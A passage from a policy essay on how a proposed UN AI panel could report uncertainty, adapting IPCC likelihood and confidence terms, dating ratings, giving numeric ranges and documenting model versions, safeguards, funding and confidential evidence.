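A probability was useful for the laboratory trial, where the question was clear, but not for METR's three estimates or the question on which experts were divided. In each case, readers needed to know what the evidence was and why it was weak. This favours describing evidence and agreement for every important finding and adding a probability wherever the question is well defined. The InterAcademy Council recommended much the same to the IPCC in 2010.

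The AI panel would also have to drop the IPCC's rule of giving probabilities only when confidence is high, or most of its report would contain no probabilities. People might then quote poorly supported numbers without mentioning their low confidence rating. The panel could reduce this risk by giving ranges instead of single figures, and by giving no number when its members can't defend even a wide range.

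Each rating should be dated and list the models it covers. Morse and colleagues propose updates every six months, and Velasco and colleagues also think AI requires faster reporting than traditional panels offer. The UN panel could use its thematic briefs to revise or withdraw ratings, and state in advance what would trigger a revision, such as a new trial. But frequent changes make it harder for officials to plan, so the panel would need to explain whether a rating changed because the models improved or because the evidence improved.

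The panel should print numbers beside its probability terms, because readers of climate reports often misjudged the words on their own. Numbers can also distinguish between small probabilities of an AI catastrophe. The lowest term on the IPCC's likelihood scale, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything from 0 to 1%, so it applies to both a 1 in 200 chance and a 1 in a million chance, which call for very different responses. However, experts will seldom have enough evidence to choose between such small probabilities.

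The rating of the evidence probably belongs in a separate sentence from the likelihood, though the support for this comes from outside AI. American intelligence agencies already require this separation. *Financial climate risk* (2024) cites a 2007 analysis of IPCC reports by Risbey and Kandlikar, which noted that pairing low confidence with a very high or very low likelihood could cause confusion. Assessments of severe AI risks would often contain that combination. Separate sentences are easier to quote selectively, so the panel would have to repeat both in its summary and press releases.

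With these choices, the finding from the laboratory trial might read as follows, again with an invented range:

- Language models available in mid-2025, without safety filters, probably helped novices with typical laboratory tasks (60–85% probability).
- The evidence is limited to one trial, and the result was smaller than experts had predicted.
- The panel assessed this in October 2026 and will review it when a trial of newer models appears.

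This takes three sentences where the IPCC would use one, which is practical for a few dozen important findings but not for a whole report. The IPCC's shorter ratings already make its reports hard to read, according to *Uncertainty*.

A traceable account for AI would have to contain more than it does in an IPCC report. Besides explaining the rating, it should record which model version the researchers tested, whether safeguards were on, how they treated cheating, who paid for the work and who could block publication. IPCC authors can usually point readers to published papers, but some AI evidence will remain confidential. In those cases the panel could disclose that it used confidential material, describe the kind of material, and state what rating the public evidence alone would support. Readers could then compare the two ratings to see how much the conclusion depends on evidence they can't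 check.
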